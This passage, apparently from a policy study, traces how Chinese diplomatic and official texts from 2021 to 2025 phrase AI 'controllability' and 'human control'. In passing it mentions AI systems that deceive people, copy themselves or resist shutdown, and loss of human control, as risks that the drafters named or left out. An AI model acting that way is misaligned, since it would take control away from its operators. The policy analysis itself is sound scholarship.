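Less than three months later, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI to the weapons convention's review conference in Geneva. Huanqiu reported that Li spoke of coordinating AI's development and governance and ensuring that its development is 安全、可靠、可控. The sentence closely follows the preamble to the 2019 principles. It is the earliest clear case so far of a Chinese diplomat putting the three-part phrase directly to other governments.

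The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says countries should keep improving the "security, reliability and manageability" of AI technologies, where "manageability" probably translates 可控性 (controllability). It then says that weapon systems "must be under human control" and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. The paper thus applies controllability to AI technology in general and human control to weapons.

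The ministry also asked for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life cycle, training for operators, and measures against misuse and malicious use. It wanted humans to remain ultimately responsible, but it did not require a person to approve each target. It also warned against arms races and strategic miscalculation. Similarly, Roberts and colleagues found that Chinese officials worried about unintended escalation and the lack of agreed norms.

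The following summer China explained what human control over a weapon meant. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the delegation proposed to divide autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would ban, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. The unacceptable class has the five features from 2018. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they "are always under human control", and the delegation stated what that means:

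- people can use them in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way;
- people can suspend them at any time;
- they comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians, keeping harm proportionate and taking precautions.

This is the most direct official explanation of "always under human control" from these years, and it requires human supervision. A weapon could find, select and attack targets by itself and still meet this standard if it complied with the law of war and someone could halt it. The delegation added that autonomy outside the "killing chain", for example in a reconnaissance drone, raises no humanitarian concern, and that each country should choose its own measures for acceptable weapons.

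A missile that picks its own target after launch and that nobody can recall, but that doesn't learn, would fall between the two classes. China's proposed ban applies only to weapons with all five features, and this missile lacks evolution. It isn't acceptable either, because it fails the test of suspension. A government could cite the definition of acceptable weapons as evidence of strict human control, even though the proposed ban would not cover such a missile.

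The UN issued the working paper only in English. The version that China (2022) first submitted, dated July, is labelled an unofficial translation. The English phrase "always under human control" matches CSET's translation of the 2021 norms, but the match alone doesn't show that the drafters used the same Chinese words.

### An ethics paper at a weapons meeting

On 16 November 2022 China submitted another paper to a meeting of the weapons convention's members, this time on the ethics of AI in general. Xinhua (2022), the state news agency, reported that Li Song told the meeting AI should be "safe, reliable, controllable" and serve sustainable development and the well-being of all mankind. The paper, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance of AI* (2022), uses the same three adjectives in its introduction, then mentions the 2021 military paper and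 makes recommendations on regulation, research, use and international cooperation.

The phrase "always under the control of humans" appears in the recommendations on research and development. Under these, governments should require developers to discipline themselves, build ethics into their work, avoid the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences and ensure that AI stays under human control. Under the next sentence, developers should make algorithms secure and controllable and build systems that people can verify, trace and predict. For the first time in these diplomatic texts, the rule of permanent human control covers every kind of AI. It also has a clear chain of responsibility, in which governments instruct developers and developers control AI.

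The placement of human control suggests an engineering meaning. The drafters made it something developers must ensure, alongside explainable and reliable algorithms, rather than putting it in the separate part on use, which covers illegal applications, privacy and staff training. But they did not describe what would happen if developers failed, and "serious consequences" could as easily refer to discrimination or accidents as to a system that escapes its operators.

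Chinese diplomats have since treated the ethics paper and the military paper as a pair. China's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which elaborates one of Xi's foreign policy programmes, mentions them together under the security governance of AI. In November 2025, China's *Working paper* (2025) to the weapons convention listed both among China's proposals for regulating military AI. This is an odd way to describe the 2022 ethics paper, whose recommendations don't mention weapons. The 2025 listing shows how Chinese diplomats wanted to present the ethics paper three years later, and is weaker evidence of what its drafters meant in 2022.

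### Nuclear decisions and military AI, 2024 to 2026

Human control next appeared in a military statement on 16 November 2024, when Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima. The two leaders agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The newspaper Dawn reported that the Chinese government's summary made the same point.

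The statement requires humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would exclude a machine that launches a nuclear strike on its own authority. It does not cover AI that detects incoming missiles or advises a president, although a leader might rely heavily on such a system when deciding. The statement is both narrower and stricter than China's 2022 position on autonomous weapons, under which a machine could decide to attack as long as someone could halt it. The next sentence of the readout, on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", uses the same words as China's 2021 paper. The American officials who wrote the readout may have accepted a Chinese formula, or both sides may have used ordinary diplomatic language. In the Chinese account, by Xinhua's Han and Yang, Xi also named AI, along with climate change, as a global challenge on which the two countries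 needed to cooperate.

In April 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs returned to weapons as a whole in a submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). The ministry asked states to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable" and, under the heading of a people-centred approach, to ensure that weapon systems are under human control. It also recalled the 2023 Initiative's call for a prudent and responsible attitude to military AI. The Chinese version, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, uses 安全、可靠、可控 unchanged, but its wording for human control is 确保由人控制相关武器系统, "ensure that people control the relevant weapon systems". This is plain prose and uses 人, "a person" or "people", instead of 人类, "humankind". A reader of the English alone would think that the ministry had repeated the official formula.

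In November 2025 the State Council Information Office issued a white paper on arms control. The text on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs groups AI with outer space and cyberspace as new frontiers that create "a new focus of strategic security". The drafters wanted the UN to play a pivotal role in making rules and denied that rules made by blocs of countries could replace universal ones. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares the white paper with those of 1995 and 2005 and describes a leap, because arms control now extends to AI and to controls on technology. Control here means control by states over one another's weapons and technology, which could fail even if operators kept control of every machine.

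The most vivid official warning about losing control of military AI came from the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, on 11 March 2026. He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang said that unrestricted militarisation of AI, with algorithms holding power over life and death, could lead to 技术失控, "technological loss of control", and might even bring about the disaster in the film *The Terminator*. In Jiang's account, the loss of control results from a government's choice, so states can prevent it by restraining their use of AI. Since Jiang was criticising a rival's armed forces, the remark is better evidence of what a Chinese official was willing to say in public than of how Chinese planners rank the risk.

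The English version of Jiang's answer includes a commitment that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", which is not in the Chinese. Jiang said only that the military use of AI should be 由人主导, "led by people". This sounds looser, since a person can lead an operation without controlling each weapon in it. The translators may have taken the extra words from China's earlier papers, in which human control of weapons had by then become a standard position.

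### What the general phrase inherited

The table compares the code of ethics with the two position papers that followed it.

| Element | Code of ethics, September 2021 | Military paper, December 2021 | Ethics paper, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be under human control | AI | Weapon systems | AI |
| Power to stop the system at any time | Yes | Yes | Not in the recommendations |
| Right to refuse or leave AI services | Yes | No | Not in the recommendations |
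| Humans bear final responsibility | Yes | Yes | Not in the recommendations, which ask only for accountability mechanisms |
| Warning against premature use of technologies with serious consequences | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI that is verifiable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy | Yes | No | Yes |

The military paper seems to borrow from the civilian code. It repeats the code's statement on final responsibility and, like the code, links human control to the power to stop a system. It also asks countries to respect "national or regional" ethical norms, a phrase the committee had used in September. The similarity is harder to see in English because CSET's translation of the code has humans "terminate" AI systems, while the foreign ministry's translation of the paper has them "suspend" weapons. The committee's verb, 中止, is closer to "suspend".

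The 2022 ethics paper then drew on both the civilian code and the military paper. Its recommendations on research follow the code's articles on the same subject point by point, from self-discipline through data quality to bias. Its warning about premature use comes almost word for word from the military paper. On this evidence, the rule that AI must always be under human control came from the civilian code, and Chinese diplomats brought it into international politics through an arms forum.

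Similar wording does not prove that one text borrowed from another, however. The term "human control" was in common use in Geneva well before 2021. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a British paper on human control over targeting and one by the International Committee of the Red Cross on whether ethics provides a basis for human control. The expert group agreed that year that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*. The Chinese committee could have taken the idea from these debates, from foreign codes of ethics or from everyday speech.

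Some shared phrases are also too common to show that one text influenced another. The opening of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and the 2021 military paper both use the phrase "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". This is a slogan from Xi's wider security policy that Chinese diplomats use in many settings, so it doesn't show that the Initiative grew out of arms control. The warning about premature use is more distinctive, and the ethics paper's explicit mention of the military paper is better evidence than any similarity in wording.

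Even if the later drafters clearly borrowed the words, that would not show what they meant by them. The code gave control partly to users, who could refuse a service, and the weapons papers gave it to operators, who could halt an attack. The 2022 recommendations mention neither group beside the phrase and place the duty on developers. The general phrase therefore carries over only part of its meaning from each source, and it owes more to the civilian code, which already applied it to all AI. It cannot be only about weapons, because the 2022 recommendations cover every kind of AI research.

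The code and the weapons papers most clearly share the idea that people can stop a system at any time. This is also the part closest to preventing loss of control, but the 2022 ethics paper leaves it out of its recommendations. Its drafters may have thought that "always under the control of humans" already implied it. They may also have preferred a duty that governments could interpret for themselves.

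## 2023: the Security Council debate and the Global AI Governance Initiative

Two weeks after China submitted its ethics paper in Geneva, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text. It gained 100 million users in two months. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2023) said he was "shocked and impressed" by the new systems. *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Shanghai foreign-policy institute SIIS, said that people seemed to have reached the threshold of artificial general intelligence.

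On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Three Chinese researchers also signed it, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). One of them, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, briefed the UN Security Council seven weeks later.

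### China's statement to the Security Council

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Britain held the presidency that month and had made the meeting one of its main events, according to What's In Blue's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published the day before. Guterres spoke first, followed by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and then Zeng.

Before China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke, several speakers had described AI escaping human control. Clark said the threats came from AI systems' potential for misuse and their unpredictability, and warned that a system might show problems after release that nobody had noticed during development. According to the UN's Chinese record, Zeng, giving his personal views, said that AI might cause human extinction in the short or the long term. He added that nobody had yet given a superintelligence a practical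 reason to protect people, and that finding one could take decades. Mozambique's delegate feared that the technology was advancing too fast to stay safely controllable, which the UN's translators rendered as 不再安全可控, "no longer safe and controllable". They evidently thought that the old phrase from disputes over foreign suppliers also suited a technology that escapes its makers' control.

Zhang began with more ordinary problems: data privacy, false information, social inequality and disrupted employment. He also described misuse by terrorists or extremists as a significant threat to peace. He called AI a double-edged sword and said that whether it turned out good or evil depended on how humankind used it, regulated it and balanced development with security. This is the "control of use" reading, and he framed the whole speech around it.

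He then set out five principles. Under the first, "ethics first", he wanted to keep AI from becoming a 脱缰的野马, a wild horse that has slipped its reins. Reuters led with this image, and the South China Morning Post ran the story as *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*. The horse in Zhang's sentence is "this technology" as a whole, though the line sounds like a warning about rogue machines. His remedy was ethical norms, laws and policies that each country would adapt to its own conditions. That is close to the 2017 plan's concern with steering the development of AI.

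The second principle comes closer to loss of control. Its heading is 坚持安全可控, "safety and controllability" in the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), the English record. Zhang said that AI's development and use involved many uncertainties and that safety was the bottom line. He then asked for:

- mechanisms to warn of risks and respond to them, so that "risks beyond human control" do not occur;
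- assurance that machines do not kill autonomously;
- checks and evaluation over the whole life cycle of AI, so that humankind can stop it at critical moments;
- clear lines of responsibility at leading technology companies, which should avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences.

The first request refers to 超出人类掌控的风险, "risks beyond human control". The phrase describes the risk, not the AI, as beyond human control, so it doesn't necessarily imply a machine that resists its operators. A pandemic or a financial panic can also be beyond human control. Zhang's verb, 掌控 ("to have in hand"), also differs from 控制, the word used in the official formula.

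The request about stopping AI is more exact. Zhang, speaking in Chinese, used the word 停止键, literally "stop key". The English record has "pause button", while *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023) has "stop button". Chinese diplomats had previously asked for this feature only in weapons, although the domestic code of 2021 applied it to all AI. In New York, Zhang asked for it in a sentence about the whole life cycle of AI. He also asked companies not to develop dangerous technologies, which went further than the two position papers' warnings against using them prematurely.

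The most natural reading of Zhang's remark about a stop button is that people should be able to stop any AI system whose failure would be grave, including a weapon. He addressed military AI separately in his fifth principle, where he opposed the pursuit of military hegemony and the misuse of AI weapons. The duties he placed on technology companies also suggest that he meant more than weapons. Some doubt remains, because the Security Council deals with war and peace and the sentence before the remark is about machines that kill, so a listener could have taken the button to be a feature of weapons.

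Zhang did not use the full three-part phrase or "always under human control". He mentioned the 2017 plan for its principles on technological leadership, the market and open source, not for its wording on control. On another occasion he used "control" in a different sense, complaining, as Zhao reported in the South China Morning Post, that in the United States many aspects of AI were controlled "at the corporate level" and not by governments. That complaint was about who governs the technology, which is a separate question from whether an AI system obeys the people running it.

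### "Controllable" in the opening of the Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, three months after the debate. It has three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals. "Controllable" appears in the introduction and "always under human control" in the fifth proposal.

The introductory sentence can be traced to earlier Chinese texts. In the Security Council, Zhang had quoted a Chinese policy paper of February 2023 that called for an international mechanism open to all and for a governance framework and standards based on broad consensus. On 23 August, Xi spoke in Johannesburg to the leaders of the other BRICS countries, Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. According to a bilingual text of the speech, *Seeking Development Through Solidarity and Cooperation and Shouldering Our Responsibility for Peace* (Xi, 2023), he called for a framework and standards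 in nearly the same words and said their purpose was to keep raising the 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 of AI technologies. The official English is "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable".

The Initiative repeats this sentence almost character for character. Its Chinese text begins the sentence with 我们重申, "we reiterate", which makes sense if the phrase refers to the Johannesburg speech. The English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has "We call on all countries" instead, so an English reader can't tell that the sentence is a repetition.

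In Johannesburg the sentence came in a passage on political and security cooperation, just after remarks on Ukraine and a plan for a BRICS study group on AI. Xi spoke of fending off risks together without naming any. The Initiative's introduction is nearly as general. It mentions "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and asks countries to exchange information, cooperate on technology and agree on standards. States are therefore the ones meant to make AI technology controllable. The sentence does not specify whether "controllable" means that operators can stop the technology, that a regulator can supervise it or that a foreign supplier cannot cut it off.

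The Initiative turns the three adjectives into nouns with the suffix 性, which works like "-ness" or "-ity", and asks countries to raise these qualities continually (不断提升). This treats controllability as a matter of degree. The Initiative also calls for AI to be under human control from beginning to end (始终), a requirement that allows no degrees.

Xi and the drafters also added a fourth quality, 公平性. The English version translates it as "equitable" in the introduction, which suggests fair access for poorer countries, but as "fairness" in the seventh proposal, which opposes bias in data and algorithms. The Chinese word in the introduction could mean either. If it means an absence of bias, all four qualities are properties that engineers can build into a system.

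### "Under human control" in the fifth proposal

The fifth proposal has two sentences. In the first, the Global AI Governance Initiative calls for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, "agile governance", and management by tier and category to allow a quick and effective response. This means sorting AI into classes and applying stricter rules to the more dangerous ones. The Chinese sentence has no subject, but the work it describes belongs mainly to regulators.

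The second sentence has a subject, 研发主体, which the official English translates as "R&D entities". The term covers anyone who develops AI, whether a company, a university or a state laboratory. The drafters tell these developers to do four things:

- improve the explainability and predictability of AI, meaning that people can find out why a system produced a result and foresee what it will do;
- make data more authentic and accurate;
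- ensure that AI "always remains under human control";
- build trustworthy technology that people can review, monitor and trace.

The sentence closely resembles the research recommendations in China's 2022 ethics paper. But the Initiative omits the warning against premature use of technologies with serious consequences, which had appeared in both earlier position papers. It also omits the power to stop a system, which Zhang had asked for in July.

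Other proposals deal with other people and other dangers. The table shows how the drafters divided them up.

| Subject | Place in the Initiative | Who is to act | What they are to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable technology | Introduction | All countries | Agree on standards that make AI more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable |
| Interference in other states | Second proposal | Those who supply AI to other countries | Obey local law; refrain from manipulating opinion and spreading disinformation |
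| Terrorists and criminals | Third proposal | Countries together | Prevent and fight misuse and malicious use |
| Military AI | Third proposal, next sentence | All countries, especially major ones | Take a prudent and responsible attitude |
| Supply chains | Fourth proposal | Countries | Refrain from blocking others through monopolies and coercive measures |
| Human control | Fifth proposal | Developers | Ensure that AI always remains under human control |

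The second proposal is stricter in Chinese than in English. The Chinese text requires suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty, follow their laws and 接受他国法律管辖, "accept the jurisdiction of their laws". The official English version omits the last requirement. A government that wanted legal authority over a foreign chatbot could cite this proposal's language on sovereignty, but not the proposal on human control.

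### What the placement suggests

The Initiative gives better grounds than any earlier Chinese diplomatic text for reading "human control" as a statement about how AI systems behave. Developers can change how a system works, how predictable it is and whether it accepts correction. They have much less power over what a criminal does with it once it is on the market, and none over whether a government uses it to interfere in an election. A duty that only developers carry therefore makes most sense if it concerns something they can build into a system.

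The surrounding requirements fit this reading, since they would all help someone trying to keep a powerful system from acting against its operators' wishes. Operators who cannot predict what a system will do may not know when to intervene, and if they cannot explain its behaviour, they may not know what to correct. Monitoring lets operators notice a problem, and records let them find out when it began.

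The Initiative's separation of subjects also supports this argument. If "under human control" were its general term for preventing misuse of AI, the obvious place for the phrase would be the sentence on terrorists and criminals. That sentence uses the usual words for misuse, 恶用滥用, and the Initiative keeps "human control" for developers. It also has separate sentences on the armed forces and supply chains. The Initiative thus covers four of the five readings that the Chinese vocabulary allows in other sentences, with different wording. Clark's July briefing also separates misuse from unpredictable systems, though nothing shows that the drafters took the distinction from him.

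The Chinese wording strengthens the case. The Initiative asks developers to keep improving explainability and predictability and to raise the quality of data, goals that they can approach gradually, but for human control it uses 确保…始终, "ensure … always". It uses the same construction in its first proposal, where AI must always develop in a direction that benefits human civilisation. The Initiative therefore has separate sentences for steering the technology's development, the main concern of the 2017 plan, and for control over AI itself.

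### Testing the argument

The placement is good evidence that developers have to control how their systems behave. It is weaker evidence that the drafters were thinking about loss of control in the strict sense, because behaviour covers much more than escape. For example, if a bank's software rejects loan applicants for reasons nobody can explain, it fails the test of explainability and may well be unfair, but the bank can still switch it off at any time.

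The request for authentic and accurate data suggests a concern with such everyday failures. Poor data makes a system give wrong answers, and a chatbot that invents facts annoys its users and sometimes endangers them. Better data does little to ensure that people can stop an advanced system that resists them. A sentence that lists human control alongside data quality reads more like a checklist for responsible engineering than a response to one grave threat.

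Traceability and monitoring serve ordinary regulation just as well. If a false rumour spreads through an AI service, officials can use records to find out which company's model produced it and who asked for it. The Chinese words 可审核 and 可监督, "auditable" and "open to supervision", suggest an outside inspector at least as much as an engineer, and in China that inspector would usually be a state body. "Control" could therefore include political control through the same technical features, even if the remarks on sovereignty appear elsewhere.

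The first sentence of the proposal can also be read as covering control over how AI is used. It does not specify whether officials should rank AI's risk by what a model can do or by what someone uses it for. The same image-recognition program might be harmless in a camera and dangerous in a hospital. If the risk levels depend on use, the developers' duties in the next sentence may too.

Subjects covered in separate sentences can still overlap. A company that builds an autonomous weapon is also a developer, and the Initiative makes no exception for it. In a 2022 paper, Chinese diplomats had written that acceptable weapons "are always under human control". A delegate who remembered that paper could fairly apply the Initiative's wording to weapons, although its sentence on military AI calls only for prudence and responsibility.

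The most serious weakness is that the drafters named no danger. They did not write 失控, "loss of control", or mention systems that deceive people, copy themselves or resist being shut down. They could easily have done so. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, warned that same month of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Three prominent Chinese scholars, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue, were co-authors. Zhang Jun had spoken in July of risks beyond human control. The drafters may have been cautious, or may have followed the diplomatic convention of stating principles without giving reasons. They may also have had no single danger in mind.

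The July statement, which the same government made three months earlier, helps a little here. In it, Zhang linked controllability with testing over the life cycle and with the ability to stop a system. The fifth proposal also begins with testing and then asks developers to ensure human control. Together, the two texts give fair grounds for thinking that Chinese officials wanted the phrase to cover AI that people can no longer stop. But Zhang was explaining a different phrase, "safety and controllability", and nobody has shown that the same officials wrote both texts.

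On balance, "always remains under human control" in the Initiative is best read as a duty on developers to build systems that people can understand, supervise and correct. An AI system escaping its operators' control would plainly breach that duty, but so would lesser failures. The drafters did not indicate which failures worried them most.

### How China presented and circulated it

On the day Xi announced the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained it in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The spokesperson said that it covered the development, security and governance of AI, and listed its "core components". These included AI for the good of humanity, equality between countries, opposition to exclusive groups, a possible UN institution for AI and help for developing countries, but not human control.

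The spokesperson did mention controllability, but linked it to a different measure. In the Initiative's introduction, agreed frameworks and standards are meant to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", whereas the spokesperson's summary gives that role to testing based on risk levels, which comes from the first half of the fifth proposal. The summary thus has the phrase from the introduction where the full text has human control.

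This could mean that the ministry regarded the two phrases as interchangeable, with "controllable" as shorthand for human control. If so, the spokesperson's summary would be an official explanation of the three-part phrase, and one that ties it to the testing of systems. But the spokesperson was condensing eleven proposals into one paragraph, also left out terrorism, military use, privacy and interference in other states, and may have omitted human control only for brevity. The safer conclusion is that the ministry associated controllability with technical testing, and that on the first day it did not consider human control one of the Initiative's main selling points.

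The Initiative's clause on human control, in the fifth of its eleven proposals, was easy to miss. *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023), in the state-run Global Times, emphasised China's openness instead, contrasting it with an American "blockade" on technology. AGORA, an American database of AI policy documents, also leaves human control out of its summary of the Initiative, which mentions opposition to misuse, disinformation and violations of sovereignty. Its summary of Zhang's July speech does mention human control of AI systems.

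The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, also published the Initiative on 18 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Initiative*. The commerce ministry credited the regulator's website when it reposted the English text nine days later. The regulator's role in publishing the Initiative is a reason to take the supervisory reading of "monitored and traced" seriously, though it does not show who wrote that sentence.

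On 23 October, Zhang sent the text to Guterres "for your reference" and asked him to circulate it to the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The UN distributed it a week later as document A/78/565. Any member state can request this without a vote, so the document number is not evidence that other governments accepted the Initiative.

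Zhang asked for circulation under five items on the Assembly's agenda:

- information and communications technologies for sustainable development;
- science and technology for sustainable development;
- information security;
- the convention on biological weapons;
- the criminal use of information technology.

None of these items is about autonomous weapons or advanced AI as such, for which the Assembly had no obvious item that autumn. The choice fits a broad text on development and security. The items on crime and biological weapons are closer to the Initiative's sentence on misuse than to its sentence on human control, although the Initiative does not mention biological weapons.

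The UN document gives English as its original language. Its annex uses the foreign ministry's English wording, including "always remains under human control", and omits the Chinese version's phrases about reiterating an earlier position and accepting other countries' jurisdiction. Diplomats who relied on the annex read a slightly different Initiative from the one published in Chinese, but the two versions agree on human control.

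In early November, Vice-Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui cited the Initiative at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and called for AI to remain under human control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. The spokesperson had left out the clause on human control. At the summit, the UK government recorded misuse and loss of control as separate concerns.

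## 2024 and 2025: which phrase was repeated and which was left out

In 2024 and 2025, Chinese drafters put "controllable" into nearly every major AI text addressed to other governments. They used "human control" less often, mostly when discussing weapons. None of the written declarations and plans contains 失控, "loss of control".

Most of these texts are about economic growth and poorer countries' access to AI, subjects that give little reason to discuss machines escaping their operators' control. It is therefore hard to know what the omission of a phrase means.

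### The Shanghai Declaration, July 2024

On 4 July 2024 the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued a declaration on global AI governance. Its Chinese and English texts, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN panel, contain "controllable" twice.

The first use is in the opening, where the stated aim is to promote AI while ensuring its 安全性、可靠性、可控性和公平性, "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The 2023 Initiative applied the same four nouns to AI technologies, whereas the declaration applies them to 发展过程, the "process of development". The 2017 plan similarly required development to stay controllable. The second use is in the part on governance, where the participants agree to share their practices in testing, certifying and regulating AI so that the technology is safe, controllable and reliable. Regulators or testing laboratories would do most of that work.

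The declaration's passage on safety borrows from the Initiative more selectively. It omits the demand for explainable and predictable systems and the clause on human control, but keeps, in almost the same words, the neighbouring demand for technology that people can review, monitor and trace. The Initiative gave these duties to developers, but the declaration introduces them with a need to "strengthen regulation" (加强监管), which is a job for governments.

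The next sentence keeps part of the idea. The Initiative had recommended using AI to guard against the risks of AI, and the declaration adds the condition 在人类决策与监管下, "under human decision-making and supervision". (The official English has the weaker "on the basis of".) The condition covers only automated safeguards, such as a program that screens another program's output, so it is much narrower than a rule for all AI. But it does concern people's authority over a machine, not only over other people.

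The dangers named around these passages are familiar ones: leaks of personal data, hacking, disinformation, terrorists and organised crime.

### The capacity-building plan, September 2024

China published an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan in September 2024, following a UN General Assembly resolution it had promoted on the same subject. "Capacity-building" here means helping developing countries acquire computers, data and trained people. The plan has five goals and ten promised actions, including joint laboratories and ten workshops by the end of 2025, and only the last action mentions risk.

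The fifth goal has the three-part phrase as its heading, 确保人工智能安全可靠可控, "Ensure AI Safety, Reliability and Controllability". A heading with a paragraph beneath it is the nearest thing in these two years to an official explanation of the phrase. The paragraph asks for:

- fairness and non-discrimination;
- common frameworks and standards for assessing risk, under the UN, that take account of developing countries' interests;
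- joint study of the risks in research and applications, with technologies and policies to deal with them;
- assurance that the design and use of AI contribute to human well-being.

The list includes neither an operator's power to stop a system nor independence from foreign suppliers. The paragraph describes governments agreeing on how to judge AI, which best fits the "control of use" reading. But the heading may only be a label for a mixed paragraph. The plan was also written for countries that mostly buy AI from others, and they had more reason to worry about who sets the standards than about who can switch off a frontier model.

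Beijing was still interested in human control that autumn. Seven weeks later, Xi and Biden issued their statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. The subject was the "development and supervision" (发展和监管) of AI, and Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. The session was a domestic event, but some of its language soon appeared in diplomatic texts.

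In the state media report, Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented" opportunities and "unprecedented" risks and challenges. The Chinese text uses two different words, as shown in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, a side-by-side Chinese and English version from CSIS, a Washington research centre. The opportunities are 前所未有, the ordinary term for "unprecedented", and the risks are 前所未遇, "never before encountered".

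Xi then asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical norms. He also wanted systems for 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应, "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", all with the aim of making AI safe, reliable and controllable. In 2018 he had asked officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks" before using the same three adjectives. The 2025 version adds emergency response, for risks that prevention fails to stop.

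The state is responsible for these three functions, much as it is in a flood or an epidemic. They would be as useful against a wave of automated fraud or a cyberattack on a power grid as against an AI system that nobody can shut down. Monitoring technology rather than users suggests some concern with what the systems themselves can do, but only weakly, because the report gives no example of what officials should look for.

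The report also uses "controllable" in 自主可控, where it concerns dependence on foreign chips and software. CSIS's translation renders that expression as two adjectives, "autonomous, controllable", so nothing in the English shows that the meaning has changed. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing about the session in DigiChina's *Forum*, thought the leadership probably saw falling behind in AI under American technology controls as an existential threat.

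### How specialists read the session

Helen Toner was struck by what the report left out. It mentions "rapid progress" but not generative AI, large language models, reasoning models or agents. It also omits artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, by then common topics in Silicon Valley. She concluded that the leaders did not want to put the newer issues at the centre, at least before an outside audience and perhaps in their own thinking too. She saw the choice of lecturer as further evidence, since Zheng was a machine-learning researcher of an older school who worked on computer vision and pattern recognition. She did not infer that the leaders were ignorant of recent developments, because Chinese bodies had been writing standards and rules for generative AI.

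Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He called the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulation to follow soon. Singer also noticed that Xi had called AI a public good, a term found in a 2024 statement by scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. He took this as a sign that ideas from the international safety debate were reaching Chinese leaders.

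That last inference is weak. In the report, the public-good sentence comes after the passage on risk and opens a passage on cooperation with developing countries. It is used there as an argument for sharing AI, which a leader with no interest in loss of control could also have made.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou took a position between the two. They noted that Chinese leaders had not called AI risks "unprecedented" before and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in a document of this rank. But Xi did not name any technology or scenario. They also noted that existing Chinese regulation dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, while standards bodies and national security experts increasingly referred to advanced risks, including existential ones. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed such risks, and concluded that the speech stated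 China's existing position more strongly but did not change it.

The Shanghai Declaration used the phrase "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics", with the ordinary term 前所未有, nine months before Xi called the challenges unprecedented in April 2025. Xi's statement was new because of who made it and because he made it to the Politburo.

Toner's and Singer's assessments are both sound and largely compatible. Toner compared the report with the technology of 2025 and found it dated, while Singer compared it with earlier statements by the leadership and found it unusually strong. Neither assessment shows that "controllable" had acquired a new meaning, because the report's warning was stronger but still did not name the risks.

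Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought that Chinese policymakers tacitly supported very advanced AI so long as it had economic uses and basic safety mechanisms, and that Beijing was more likely to look for new ways to govern such systems than to suppress them. Some foreign observers assumed instead that the party's wish for control meant it would never tolerate an uncontrollable superhuman intelligence. If Costigan was right, "controllable" sets a condition on building powerful AI rather than a limit on how powerful it can be. The independent researcher Kristy Loke doubted that the leadership was aiming for artificial general intelligence at all, and saw a strategy of spreading AI through the economy.

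### The Action Plan and Li Qiang's speech, July 2025

Three months later, on 26 July 2025, the World AI Conference published a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its opening repeats Xi's sentence about opportunities and risks almost character for character, including the unusual 前所未遇, and his description of AI as an international public good. The drafters plainly worked from the April report, so it is reasonable to read the two texts together.

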